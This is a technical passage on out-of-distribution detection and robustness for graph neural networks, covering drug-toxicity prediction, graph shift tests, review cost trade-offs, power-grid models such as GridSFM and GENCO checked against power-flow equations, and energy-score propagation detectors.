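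The hub's features are ordinary, but its representation is five times as large as it would be in a network where all nodes have equal degrees. If two banks merge and their busiest accounts gain links, those accounts' representations change even though the customers behave as before.

Graph size has a similar effect when the readout sums the nodes instead of averaging them. Doubling the number of similar atoms in a molecule roughly doubles its representation, and with it the gap between the logits. A gap of 2, which gives 88% confidence, would grow to about 4, which gives 98%. Averaging prevents this but loses information about size, which may matter to the prediction.

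### The CardioTox study

In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks for Drug Discovery Under Distributional Shift*, Han, Lakshminarayanan and Liu (2021) provided an early test of how these problems affect a GNN on realistic data. They assembled CardioTox, a collection of more than 9,000 drug-like molecules. The task is to predict whether a molecule blocks hERG, a protein that helps control the heart's rhythm. They were most concerned about confident misses, which are toxic molecules that the model gives less than a 10% chance of being toxic, because these could pass to the next stage of development.

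They used three test sets. One was a random sample from the same source as the training data. The other two came from NCATS, a US research centre, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In these two sets, 84% and 82% of the molecules, respectively, had novel structures.

Over 60% of an ordinary GNN's confident misses were on molecules that shared few structural fragments with the training data. Han and colleagues attribute this to new kinds of toxic molecule that lack the toxic fragments the model knows, and so fall deep on the "safe" side of the boundary. The 60% is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than 80% of the molecules in the two shifted sets were novel. If the misses came mainly from those sets, novel molecules would not be over-represented among them.

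Their remedy, GNN-SNGP, makes the model sensitive to distance through two changes. The first is to the message-passing layers, where spectral normalisation limits how far each layer can stretch its inputs and a shortcut adds each layer's input to its output. Together these help keep different molecules from ending up with the same representation. The second change replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. It produces a variance along with each logit, and a large variance pulls the probability towards 50%.

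In the table, AUROC measures how well the model ranks toxic molecules above harmless ones, not how well it detects OOD inputs. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Each cell lists the ordinary GNN's result first and GNN-SNGP's second.

| Test set | AUROC for toxicity | Calibration error | Toxic share of confident "safe" predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
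| Same source as training | 91.9% → 93.2% | 3.7% → 2.8% | 4.05% → 3.56% |
| NCATS | 78.6% → 83.6% | 10.2% → 7.4% | 1.68% → 1.31% |
| FDA | 83.1% → 88.5% | 8.2% → 4.4% | 1.73% → 1.02% |

GNN-SNGP improved every figure, but most of the confident misses remained. It was still not a good detector of unfamiliar molecules. Its uncertainty separated distant molecules from close ones with an AUROC of 63.5% on the NCATS set and 67.8% on the FDA set, a few points better than the ordinary GNN. The ordinary GNN's 40 most confident misses give better support for the distance explanation. A version with only the new final layer was less sure about more than 80% of them, and those that improved greatly were often far from the training data.

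Later work found that the accuracy models lose on novel molecules depends on how novelty is defined. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models, 11 of them based on GNNs, on eight datasets that included hERG. Holding out whole scaffolds, the usual test of novelty, reduced accuracy only slightly more than holding out molecules at random. Holding out clusters of chemically similar molecules reduced it most. Performance on familiar molecules had a correlation of about 0.9 with performance on held-out scaffolds but only about 0.4 with performance on held-out clusters, so a laboratory that expects to test molecules very different from the training data can't safely choose a model by its ordinary test score.

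*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested over 150 combinations of model and task, and even the best model's average error was three times as high on out-of-distribution molecules as on in-distribution ones.

### Testing a batch instead of a single input

Sometimes a population shifts although no single member looks strange. If a hospital replaces its scanner, every brain network it records may change a little. Song, Thiagarajan and Kailkhura (2021), in *Preventing Failures by Dataset Shift Detection in Safety-Critical Graph Applications*, therefore compare a batch of $m$ reference graphs with a batch of $n$ new ones. All the graphs must have the same nodes, such as the same brain regions. With adjacency matrices $A_1, \dots, A_m$ for the reference batch and $B_1, \dots, B_n$ for the new one, their statistic is

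$$T' = \sum_{i,j} \left[ \frac{\sum_{k \neq l} (A_k)_{ij} (A_l)_{ij}}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{k \neq l} (B_k)_{ij} (B_l)_{ij}}{n(n-1)} \right]$$

For unweighted graphs, each product is 1 if both graphs contain the link from $i$ to $j$ and 0 otherwise, so $T'$ measures how many links the graphs within each batch have in common. The test then shuffles the graphs into two random batches of the original sizes and recalculates $T'$, typically a thousand times or more. If the original batches come from different populations, shuffling mixes unlike graphs and $T'$ falls. The test detects a shift when no more than 5% of the shuffles give a $T'$ at least as high as the original batches did.

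Detecting small shifts requires many graphs. In simulated networks of 100 nodes, Song and colleagues raised the chance of a link within a community from 10% to 12%. The test detected the change in 17% of trials with ten graphs per batch and in 81% with fifty. They also applied it to 871 brain networks from the public autism collection that Parisot and colleagues used. The test found differences between the networks of people under and over 20, both with and without autism, so a model trained on one age group could be unreliable for the other.

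A batch test can show that a hospital should re-examine its model, but not which patient's result to withhold. It also requires graphs that share nodes, so it can't be used on collections of different molecules. The shifts it detects need not be faults. For example, it easily distinguished weekday from weekend phone calls among 87 people, a difference that any sensible model of phone calls should already cover.

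### When a review is worth its cost

Flagging an input is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 10,000, a review costs 50, and reviewers always find the right answer. If $p$ is the chance that the model is wrong, accepting its answer costs $10{,}000\,p$ on average, so a review is cheaper when

$$10{,}000\,p > 50, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 0.5\%$$

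At these costs, an answer that is 99% likely to be right is still worth reviewing. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the error probability above which review is worthwhile doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

The rule depends on a trustworthy value of $p$, which an overconfident model does not provide. A system that trusts the model's 99.9% confidence estimates a 0.1% chance of error and accepts the answer. If the model is actually wrong on about a fifth of unfamiliar inputs, each one the system accepts costs 2,000 on average.

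Whether a detector saves more than it costs also depends on how often the model receives unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of unfamiliar inputs and 0.2% of familiar ones, and the detector flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. The table shows the average result for 100,000 inputs at the prices above.

| | 1,000 unfamiliar inputs | 10 unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
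| Reviews | 5,750 | 5,008 |
| Errors caught | 169.9 | 11.6 |
| Cost of reviews | 287,500 | 250,400 |
| Losses avoided | 1,699,000 | 116,000 |
| Net result | gain of 1,411,500 | loss of 134,400 |

In the second case, nearly all the reviews go to familiar inputs that the detector flagged by mistake. The loss from flagging would be smaller if the threshold were stricter, reviews took fewer resources, or errors did more harm.

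*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses three metrics to separate these effects. Safety gain measures the wrong outputs a monitor stops, residual hazard measures the wrong outputs it lets through, and availability cost measures the correct outputs it blocks. In the first column of the table, the detector stops about 170 wrong outputs, lets 228 through and blocks 5,580 correct ones.

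### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss many of those errors. If it flagged all 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and nothing else, the model's 198 errors on familiar inputs would go unflagged, and reviewers would check 800 answers that were already right.

Researchers often overlook that a model can be right on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *GOLD*, a paper on detecting OOD nodes, write that models "inevitably" make inaccurate predictions on OOD data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, disagree. They simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers by telling it which images were OOD. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images.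 It did worse when the OOD images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, and it also rejected many correct answers. One classifier still got 80% of images right after a brightness change that reduced its accuracy by 13 points, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag such images.

The 7% depends on the mix of inputs. These tests added a whole set of OOD images to each ordinary test set, but unfamiliar inputs are probably rarer in most live systems, so a larger share of the errors would be on familiar ones.

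GNNs are also not always less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained GNNs to predict properties of materials while holding out groups such as oxides or cubic crystals. The models' average error was higher on the held-out group in only 153 of 264 combinations of model, property and group. In the other 111, a detector that flagged the whole group would have withheld predictions that were on average no worse than usual. The detectors they tested were also poor at picking out bad predictions. Withholding the answers they flagged closed at most 37% of the gap between withholding answers at random and withholding the worst ones first.

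Models can also be wrong about familiar molecules. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* examines pairs of molecules with nearly the same structure but very different biological activity. If one of a pair is in the training data, the other looks familiar, but the model may well predict its activity incorrectly.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. That is the right test for a safety monitor, but out-of-distribution detection is still useful because developers can measure how well a monitor catches errors only on inputs whose right answers they know, and those don't include new kinds of attack or molecule. The scores that work best on ordinary errors can also fail badly on strange inputs. Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that uncertainty about the class, measured from the softmax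 probabilities, identified misclassified nodes better than scores designed to detect unfamiliarity. Yet on one citation graph, the same measure had an AUROC of only 31.7% for distinguishing nodes with random features from normal ones.

Three of the four people who raised the objection later joined Dario and colleagues in proposing a combination of monitors. Their example is a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The first monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third runs after the model and compares the model's internal features with those from correct detections. A blurred image taken from the right position passes the first check, so only the later ones can catch it. The third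 is meant to catch familiar-looking images that the model misreads.

### Choosing the remedy

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is most useful when the correct label is not among the model's options, as when a malware classifier is given software from a new family. Better generalisation can't help in that case. Predicting errors is more useful when the inputs come from a familiar population and the model fails on ambiguous cases, provided there are enough labelled mistakes to test the predictor on.

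Generalising is better than flagging when a right answer exists and the developers can foresee the shift. A hospital that buys a new scanner wants correct diagnoses from the new images, and a model that flagged every patient would be useless. Li and colleagues warn that generalising and flagging can conflict. When they trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by over 10%.

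Drug discovery needs models that can both extrapolate and flag unfamiliar inputs, since chemists are looking for unfamiliar molecules. *Known Unknowns* (2025) presents a method that predicts property values beyond the range in its training data, which the standard models it was compared with rarely did. A measure of unfamiliarity can also guide the search without automatically excluding molecules. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance*, a review, describes a score based on how well a model can reconstruct a molecule from its internal representation. Across more than 30 datasets, the score identified out-of-distribution molecules and predicted how well classifiers would perform. Laboratory tests in the same work found seven active compounds that bore little resemblance to the training molecules and could have been discarded if every unfamiliar molecule were rejected.

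## What happens when a model of the power grid meets a grid it was not trained on?

Power grids differ from most other applications of graph learning because engineers can test a model's answer against the laws of physics without knowing the right answer. A grid is already a graph, whose nodes are buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and whose edges are the power lines and transformers between them. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, reviewed nearly 800 papers on graph learning for power systems. They found few shared benchmarks and little real-world deployment, so most of the evidence comes from simulated grids.

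### Power flow and optimal power flow

A power-flow calculation works out the electrical state of a grid from what its generators produce and its customers use. Each bus has a voltage magnitude and a voltage angle, which describes the timing of its alternating voltage relative to the rest of the grid. Engineers usually express the magnitude as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.02 "per unit" means 2% above nominal.

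Two laws named after the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff govern the result. As much current must leave a bus as enters it, and the voltage differences around any closed loop must add up to zero. Together they determine how power divides among the available routes, so an operator can't simply send it down a chosen line. For active power, the part that does useful work, the balance at bus $i$ is

$$p_i = |v_i| \sum_{j} |v_j| \left( G_{ij} \cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij} \sin\theta_{ij} \right)$$

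Here $p_i$ is generation minus demand at bus $i$, $|v_i|$ is the voltage magnitude there, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the voltage angle difference between buses $i$ and $j$. $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the electrical properties of the connection between two buses and are zero if no line joins them, so they show which buses are connected, as an adjacency matrix does. A similar equation covers reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle and helps maintain the voltage.

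Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing the cheapest generator settings that satisfy these equations and keep every voltage, line and generator within its limits.

Conventional solvers start from a guess and adjust it until the equations balance. They are accurate, but operators have many cases to solve. According to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*, MISO, which runs the grid in parts of 15 US states and Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes. That adds up to over a billion calculations a year. Solvers also slow down when the grid is under stress. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a simulated Texas grid of about 2,000 buses, a standard solver took 24 seconds at normal demand and 83 seconds after demand rose by less than 10%.

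Operators often save time with the DC approximation, a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power. A GNN could in principle give the full power flow solution, including these quantities, at a similar speed.

### Outages on a known grid

When a line fails or an operator switches it off, the graph loses an edge. A grid with 3,000 lines has 3,000 versions with one line missing and about 4.5 million with two missing, so developers can't train on all of them. The lost line's power also moves at once to the remaining routes, some of them far away. Five rounds of message passing carry information only five links, so some grid models add a component that lets distant buses exchange information directly.

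In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Arowolo and Cremer (2025) trained a graph neural network to predict grid settings using intact grids, then tested it with one line or generator disconnected at a time. In most tests, the cost of the predicted settings was within 3% of the solver's. The gap was 6.9% on one 118-bus grid, where the outages had pushed the voltage angles well outside their training range. Adding the 100 most expensive outage cases to the training data, less than 0.1% of those available, cut the gap to 1.4%.

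A new grid was a much larger shift. After training on five grids of 14 to 500 buses, the model had a cost gap of 57% on a grid of 2,000 buses. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on examples from the new grid, reduced the gap to 0.5% with 5% of the usual amount of data. A model trained from scratch on the same examples had a gap of 1.4%, so the earlier training helped, but only after fine-tuning.

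The model could be much faster than the solver. It needed about 15 milliseconds for the 2,000-bus grid, compared with 84 seconds for the solver, although Arowolo and Cremer took the solver's time from another paper.

### The Munich study of unseen grids

In *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025) tested whether building physics into a GNN helps it on a new grid. They used ENGAGE, a dataset of 3,000 simulated networks derived from ten local distribution grids. To test the models on known grids, they trained and tested on networks from all ten. To test them on unseen grids, they trained on networks from nine grids and tested on networks from the tenth, repeating this until each grid had been held out once.

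They compared a plain GNN with three physics-informed designs. One adds a penalty during training whenever the predicted voltages violate the power-balance equations. Another represents each voltage as a complex number, which combines its magnitude and angle. The third predicts only how far each voltage departs from the substation voltage. The table gives the median error, with voltages as a percentage of nominal. LinDistFlow is a simplified set of equations for distribution grids and needs no training.

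| Method | Voltage, known grids | Voltage, unseen grids | Angle, known grids | Angle, unseen grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 0.45% | 1.54% | 0.13° | 1.01° |
| Power-balance penalty | 0.44% | 1.55% | 0.11° | 1.01° |
| Complex numbers | 0.26% | 1.58% | 0.08° | 0.80° |
| Departure from substation voltage | 0.42% | 1.37% | 0.09° | 1.06° |
| LinDistFlow | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.03° | 0.03° |

The models' prediction errors grew three- to elevenfold on unseen grids. The tolerances of a common smart meter, 1% for voltage and 1° for angle, served as a rough yardstick. Every design met both tolerances on known grids, but none met the voltage tolerance on unseen ones. Across five training runs of each design, only the complex-valued one differed reliably from the plain GNN, and only in voltage error on known grids and angle error on unseen ones.

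LinDistFlow beat every GNN on both known and unseen grids. The comparison is not quite even, because LinDistFlow received transformer details that the GNNs did not, and this matters most on a new grid. But the GNN that did best on known grids also did worse than the DC approximation on unseen ones, even though that method assumes every voltage is nominal. The GNNs' speed did little to make up for this on networks this small. The plain GNN was about ten times as fast as a conventional solver, and the timing method probably overstated its advantage.

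Okoyomon and colleagues reject average error as a measure of readiness because the harm depends on the worst local error. Even on known grids, the largest errors were 9 to 30 times the median. The design with the power-balance penalty had the highest maximum voltage error, 5.3%, although its typical error was no worse than the plain GNN's. The complex-valued design was the most accurate on known grids, but on one unseen grid its maximum error, averaged over the five training runs, was 64% of nominal voltage, or nearly 150 volts on a 230-volt supply.

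The errors could also be misleadingly consistent. On the smallest grid, with 15 buses, the complex-valued design was typically wrong by 12.4%, and the middle half of its errors lay between 12.35% and 12.49%. An engineer might well trust such consistent output. But retraining the plain GNN from a different random start greatly changed its angle errors on this grid. Disagreement between retrained copies would have been a better warning than the spread of one copy's answers.

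### Which kinds of training help?

*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) studied transmission grids, which carry power over long distances, rather than the distribution grids the Munich team used. The MIT team trained three GNNs on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on a 500-bus grid outside the training data. They measured the mismatch, which is how far each bus is from satisfying the power-balance equations.

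Training the models directly to reduce the mismatch helped two of the three. The third, CANOS-PF, already had a penalty for the mismatch and did not improve. Training on all three small grids worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone, but models trained on the 500-bus grid itself still did clearly better.

Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training produced the largest gain, cutting CANOS-PF's mismatch on the new grid by 54.6%. A simpler model that ignores line properties did not improve significantly. Randomly removing lines and generators had mixed effects, perhaps because some of the resulting grids could not have operated.

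The Munich result for the power-balance penalty looks less favourable, but the methods differed. Sanghi and colleagues trained their models only to minimise the power mismatch, then tested them on the same quantity. Okoyomon and colleagues first trained on correct voltages, then added the penalty with a tiny weight. Training on physics can reduce mismatch on a new grid, but neither study found that it makes a model safe there. In the MIT tests, the mismatch at the worst bus was up to 45 times the average.

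### GridSFM

Several groups have built foundation models for the grid, which are single networks trained on many grids and then adapted. In *Scalable Heterogeneous Graph Foundation Models for Data-Driven Optimal Power Flow*, Lupo Pasini, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on three million cases from ten grids and found that fine-tuning such a model improved its predictions for outages when data were scarce.

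Microsoft released GridSFM, its model for optimal power flow, in May 2026. The model card, *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026), states that the open version was trained on about 540,000 simulated cases across 54 grids. The cases included failed lines and generators, reduced line ratings and shuffled generator costs. Microsoft's project page, *GridFM*, states that GridSFM was trained on about 200 grids.

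On new cases from the same 54 grids, the median cost gap was 2.4% and the mean was 3.9%. The DC approximation had a smaller mean gap of 2.8%, so GridSFM's advantage is that it supplies voltages and reactive power, not that it finds cheaper settings. Starting a conventional solver from GridSFM's answer (a warm start) made it 1.45 times as fast.

These tests used grids the model had been trained on. In the September paper, Bhan and colleagues report an error of 2.45% for a revised model and call the result "zero-shot", meaning that the model was tested under new operating conditions on the 54 training grids. For two grids outside the training set, with 6,470 and 10,000 buses, they fine-tuned the model on 100 solved cases each. They also added a step that moves the model's answer to a nearby one that satisfies all the constraints, which gave a cost gap of 0.57% on the 10,000-bus grid.

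An outside test in November 2026 was less encouraging. In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) ran an open version of GridSFM on 500 cases for each of two simulated grids, Texas and South Carolina. They could not establish whether either grid was in the training data. The mismatch in the table is the largest active-power mismatch at any bus, in megawatts, for the median case. An overload means that at least one line exceeded its limit.

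| Solved cases used for fine-tuning | Texas: cost gap | Texas: mismatch | Texas: cases with overload | South Carolina: cost gap | South Carolina: mismatch | South Carolina: cases with overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% | 46.0% | 325 MW | 100% |
| 10 | 0.87% | 164 MW | 99.8% | 4.51% | 166 MW | 100% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% | 8.56% | 59 MW | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.36% | 56.5 MW | 17.9% | 1.08% | 56 MW | 100% |

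Microsoft says that about ten fine-tuning cases are enough to give reasonable cost estimates on a new grid. The Texas result is consistent with this, with a cost gap of 0.87%, but nearly all of those solutions would have overloaded a line. The lowest cost gap in the table, 0.44%, came with a power mismatch of 89 MW, roughly the output of a small power station. The conventional solver's mismatch was below 0.001 MW.

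GridSFM also predicts whether a case has a workable solution. On grids it was trained on, it correctly flagged 94.3% of the impossible cases. For South Carolina, it flagged all 500 cases as impossible before fine-tuning and none after fine-tuning on 100 or 1,000 cases. The test is small, because only 12 cases were probably impossible, based on the solver failing to solve them. It still shows that a learned warning can fail on the same unfamiliar grid as the predictions it is meant to check.

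The solver ran the South Carolina calculations 1.55 times as fast when it started from the output of GridSFM fine-tuned on 1,000 cases. Starting from the DC approximation worked almost as well, making them 1.48 times as fast. Without fine-tuning, GridSFM's starting points made the solver take nearly four times as long.

### GENCO

GENCO, released in August 2026 by IBM Research and partners including the utility Hydro-Québec, uses one design for power flow, optimal power flow and state estimation, which infers the grid's state from incomplete measurements. It corrects itself by predicting the voltages, calculating the mismatch at every bus, feeding the mismatch back into the neural network and predicting again (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, *GENCO*, 2026).

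The team also published four million simulated cases on eight grids. The software that produced them scales demand with real daily and seasonal patterns and can remove several components at once. For power flow, it keeps the states that follow a failure before anyone has adjusted the generators, including those with overloaded lines. Earlier datasets mostly contained grids running within their limits, so a model trained on them would have had few examples of the aftermath of a failure.

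Puech and colleagues report that GENCO is up to 30 times as fast as a conventional solver for power flow and up to 81 times as fast for optimal power flow. Brookhaven Lab, another partner, reports a cost gap of 0.3% or less. With up to 20 components out of service, GENCO's median mismatch was about a third of the DC approximation's.

The team also tested GENCO on a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's network of about 1,200 buses. This test gives stronger evidence than simulation alone, but they had fine-tuned the model on some real data from that network, so it was not an unseen grid. Training on 100 smaller grids halved the data GENCO needed to adapt to a new grid. Brookhaven Lab calls accurate prediction on unseen grids without adaptation "an open challenge".

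Neither developer offers its model for running a live grid unaided. Microsoft describes GridSFM as a research model and rules out using it for real-time operational decisions. The company also advises against safety-critical use, infrastructure control or production use without extensive validation, and names "silently incorrect predictions" as the main danger. GENCO's developers do not present it as a replacement for the established tools in real-time operations. EU law classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk.

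### Putting the answer back into the equations

GENCO's developers recommend using physics to catch bad answers. The model evaluates all the cases, a program calculates the mismatches and checks for exceeded limits, and a conventional solver recalculates the suspect cases.

Take a grid with two buses. A power station at bus 1 supplies a city at bus 2, which needs 300 MW. Two identical circuits join them. Equipment at each end holds the voltage at its nominal value, and the circuits lose no power on the way. The balance equation then reduces to

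$$\text{power delivered} = 600\, n \sin\delta$$

where $n$ is the number of circuits in service, $\delta$ is the difference in voltage angle between the buses, and 600 MW is the theoretical maximum for one circuit. With both circuits working, $1{,}200 \sin\delta = 300$, so $\delta$ is 14.5°. If one fails, $600 \sin\delta = 300$ and $\delta$ must rise to 30°.

Suppose a GNN that has only seen the intact grid still predicts 14.5° after the failure. The check puts this angle into the equation for the grid as it now is:

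$$600 \times \sin 14.5^\circ \approx 150 \text{ MW}$$

The city needs 300 MW, so the mismatch is 150 MW. This exceeds the 5 MW threshold, so the case goes to the solver, which finds an angle of 30°. On the intact grid, a slightly inaccurate prediction of 14.3° would correspond to 296 MW, and the check would accept it.

The calculation requires no training data or known correct answer. An out-of-distribution detector checks the model's input, but this calculation checks its output, so it can catch a bad answer for a familiar grid without rejecting a good answer for an unfamiliar one.

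How much time this saves depends on how many cases go to the solver. If a model 30 times as fast as the solver screens 10,000 cases and the check rejects 5%, the total work equals

$$\frac{10{,}000}{30} + 500 \approx 833$$

solver runs, a twelvefold saving. If the check rejects everything, the total is 10,333 runs, which is slower than using the solver alone. Kemabonta and colleagues found themselves in that position, since every GridSFM prediction in their test still needed a solver. Rejections are also likely to rise when the grid is in an unusual state, and the solver may be slowest at the same time. An operator therefore needs enough computing power for a bad day, and a plan for cases that the solver can't solve either.

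### What the check misses

A solution that balances power can still be unsafe. If each circuit in the example can safely carry 200 MW, power balances at the correct angle of 30°, but the remaining circuit is overloaded by 100 MW. Power also balances at 150°, which has the same sine of 0.5, but the grid could not run stably in that state. Separate checks on line loads and angles catch both problems. GENCO's workflow needs these checks because its internal feedback covers only power balance.

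Some models are designed so that part of the mismatch is always zero. GENCO calculates certain generator outputs from the balance equations, so those quantities have no mismatch even if the predicted voltages are wrong. The error may then appear as an output that a generator cannot produce. When Arowolo and Cremer ran a power-flow calculation on their model's answers for the 118-bus grid, it removed the active-power mismatch but pushed some generators past their limits.

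The threshold is hard to set on local distribution grids, and no established one exists. Their lines are short, so a tiny error in the voltage difference between two neighbouring buses produces a large error in the calculated flow between them. Okoyomon and colleagues simulated a smart meter that measured the true voltages to within its normal tolerance. The mismatch calculated from its readings was about six times that of any of their GNNs on known grids. A strict threshold would therefore reject these nearly correct voltages.

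The check also doesn't measure cost. Suppose power costs 100 per megawatt-hour from the city's own gas plant and 30 from the distant station. Importing all 300 MW costs 9,000 an hour. A plan that imports 100 MW and generates 200 MW locally costs 23,000 an hour, yet it balances exactly and overloads nothing. An operator could run the solver on a random sample of the accepted cases to find out how often the accepted plan costs more than necessary.

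Wrong input data are harder to deal with. If one of the two circuits has failed but a faulty sensor reports both as working, the GNN and the check receive the same wrong graph, so the model predicts 14.5° and the check finds no mismatch. The actual angle is 30°, and the surviving circuit is carrying 300 MW, above its limit of 200 MW. Sending the case to the solver would not help, because the solver would use the same data. To discover the fault, the operator needs an independent measurement, such as a meter reading of the power on each circuit.

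## How do detectors recognise unfamiliar nodes and graphs?

A bank has to judge whether a fraud model's input is unfamiliar, because it can't check the model's answer against an equation as a grid operator can. Some detectors calculate an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from a trained classifier's logits. Others estimate how common similar inputs are in the training data, or learn to reject artificial outliers.

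### From logits to energy

The energy score borrows a formula from physics. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a physical system, with low-energy states more probable than high-energy ones. If the energy of node $x$ paired with class $y$ is minus the logit for that class, $E(x,y) = -\ell_y$, the distribution becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{\sum_c e^{-E(x,c)}} = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_c e^{\ell_c}}$$

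which is the softmax function. The numerator depends on one class, while the denominator depends on the node as a whole. The node's own energy, $E(x)$, is the number that makes $e^{-E(x)}$ equal to the denominator:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

Account A in the first section had logits of 1 and 2. Their exponentials add up to 10.1, so its energy is −2.3. An account with logits of −4 and −3 gets the same class probabilities, 27% and 73%, but its energy is +2.7 because neither class has much support. Softmax loses this difference when it divides by the sum of the exponentials.

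With $C$ classes, the energy lies between minus the largest logit and $\log C$ below that value. A node therefore has low energy whenever at least one class has a large logit. Any trained classifier can provide the score with almost no extra computation, but the score has the same faults as the classifier, including overconfidence on extreme features.

### Averaging energies over neighbours

GNNSafe, the detector that Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates every node's energy and then mixes it with the energies of its neighbours:

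$$E_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha E_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} E_j$$

Here $|\mathcal{N}(i)|$ is the number of neighbours and $\alpha$ is the weight on the node's own energy. By default, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and GNNSafe applies the rule twice. The rule needs no training, but it assumes that linked nodes tend to come from similar distributions.

Suppose a bank flags every account with an energy above −3, and three money-mule accounts have all paid one another. Their energies are −1, −2 and −4, so the bank would miss the third account. The rule averages that account's energy with its neighbours' mean of −1.5, which gives 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −2.75. The other two energies become −2 and −2.25, so the bank now flags all three accounts.

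The rule backfires when an out-of-distribution (OOD) node has in-distribution (ID) neighbours. Take a mule account with an energy of −1, linked only to two honest customers at −6 and −8. The customers average −7, so the mule moves to

$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (-7) = -4$$

and passes the threshold. If the customers have no other links, the first step moves them to −3.5 and −4.5. The second step leaves the mule at −4 and puts the customers at −3.75 and −4.25. One honest customer now looks more suspicious than the mule, so no choice of threshold can catch the mule without also flagging that customer. The original energies had ranked all three accounts correctly.

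With more steps, all three energies approach −4. Wu and colleagues tried between 1 and 64 steps and found that detection first improved and then got worse as the number of steps increased. They suggest that too many steps make the scores of different nodes indistinguishable.

The classifier also mixes information from neighbours before GNNSafe calculates any energy. With two rounds of message passing and two of averaging, a node's final score depends on nodes up to four links away.

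### When averaging helps

*Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains when this kind of averaging is useful. The paper's conference poster shows a six-node graph in which most links join an ID node to an OOD node. The original scores separate the two groups perfectly, but after one round of averaging, every node's score places it in the wrong group.

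Their theorem treats links as random. Two nodes of the same status, both ID or both OOD, have a link with probability $q_s$, and two nodes of different status have one with probability $q_d$. Each group contains $n$ test nodes. If the scores already separate the groups on average and

$$q_s - q_d > \frac{1}{n}$$

then adding up the neighbours' scores is unlikely to reduce the separation by much.

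The $1/n$ comes from adding up the scores of a node's neighbours. Let ID nodes have average score $a$ and OOD nodes average score $b$. An ID node has on average $nq_s$ ID neighbours and $nq_d$ OOD neighbours, so its neighbours' scores add up to $n(q_s a + q_d b)$. For an OOD node, the sum is $n(q_d a + q_s b)$. The difference is $n(q_s - q_d)(a - b)$, which is larger than the original difference, $a - b$, exactly when $q_s - q_d > 1/n$.

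The theorem is about the gap between average scores, but detection also depends on how much scores vary within each group. Suppose ID energies average −7 and OOD energies average −3, both with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that every node has ten neighbours with independent scores, and that a detector replaces each node's energy with its neighbours' average.

| Neighbours with the same status as the node | Gap between groups | Standard deviation | Gap ÷ standard deviation |
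|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 10 of 10 | 4 | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| 8 of 10 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 4 of 10 | −0.8 | 0.95 | −0.8 |

Averaging ten neighbours' scores always removes about two-thirds of the random variation, but links between in-distribution and OOD nodes also shrink the gap between the two groups' scores. If eight of a node's ten neighbours share its status, averaging improves detection. If only six do, averaging makes detection worse, even though most links still join nodes of the same status. If four do, the OOD nodes end up with lower energies than the in-distribution nodes.

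An operator can't count these links directly because it doesn't know which test nodes are OOD. GRASP (Graph-Augmented Score Propagation), the method that Ma and colleagues propose, makes a provisional guess. It treats the test nodes that the classifier labels most confidently as ID and those it labels least confidently as OOD. It then gives every training node a ratio:

$$h = \frac{\text{links to provisional ID nodes}}{\text{links to provisional OOD nodes} + 1}$$

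A training node with six links of the first kind and one of the second gets 6/2 = 3, while one with two of the first kind and three of the second gets 2/4 = 0.5. GRASP selects the half of the training nodes with the highest ratios, links them all to one another, and spreads the scores through the enlarged graph, for eight rounds by default. The selected nodes are all ID and mostly have ID neighbours, so the new links mainly reinforce the scores of ID test nodes.

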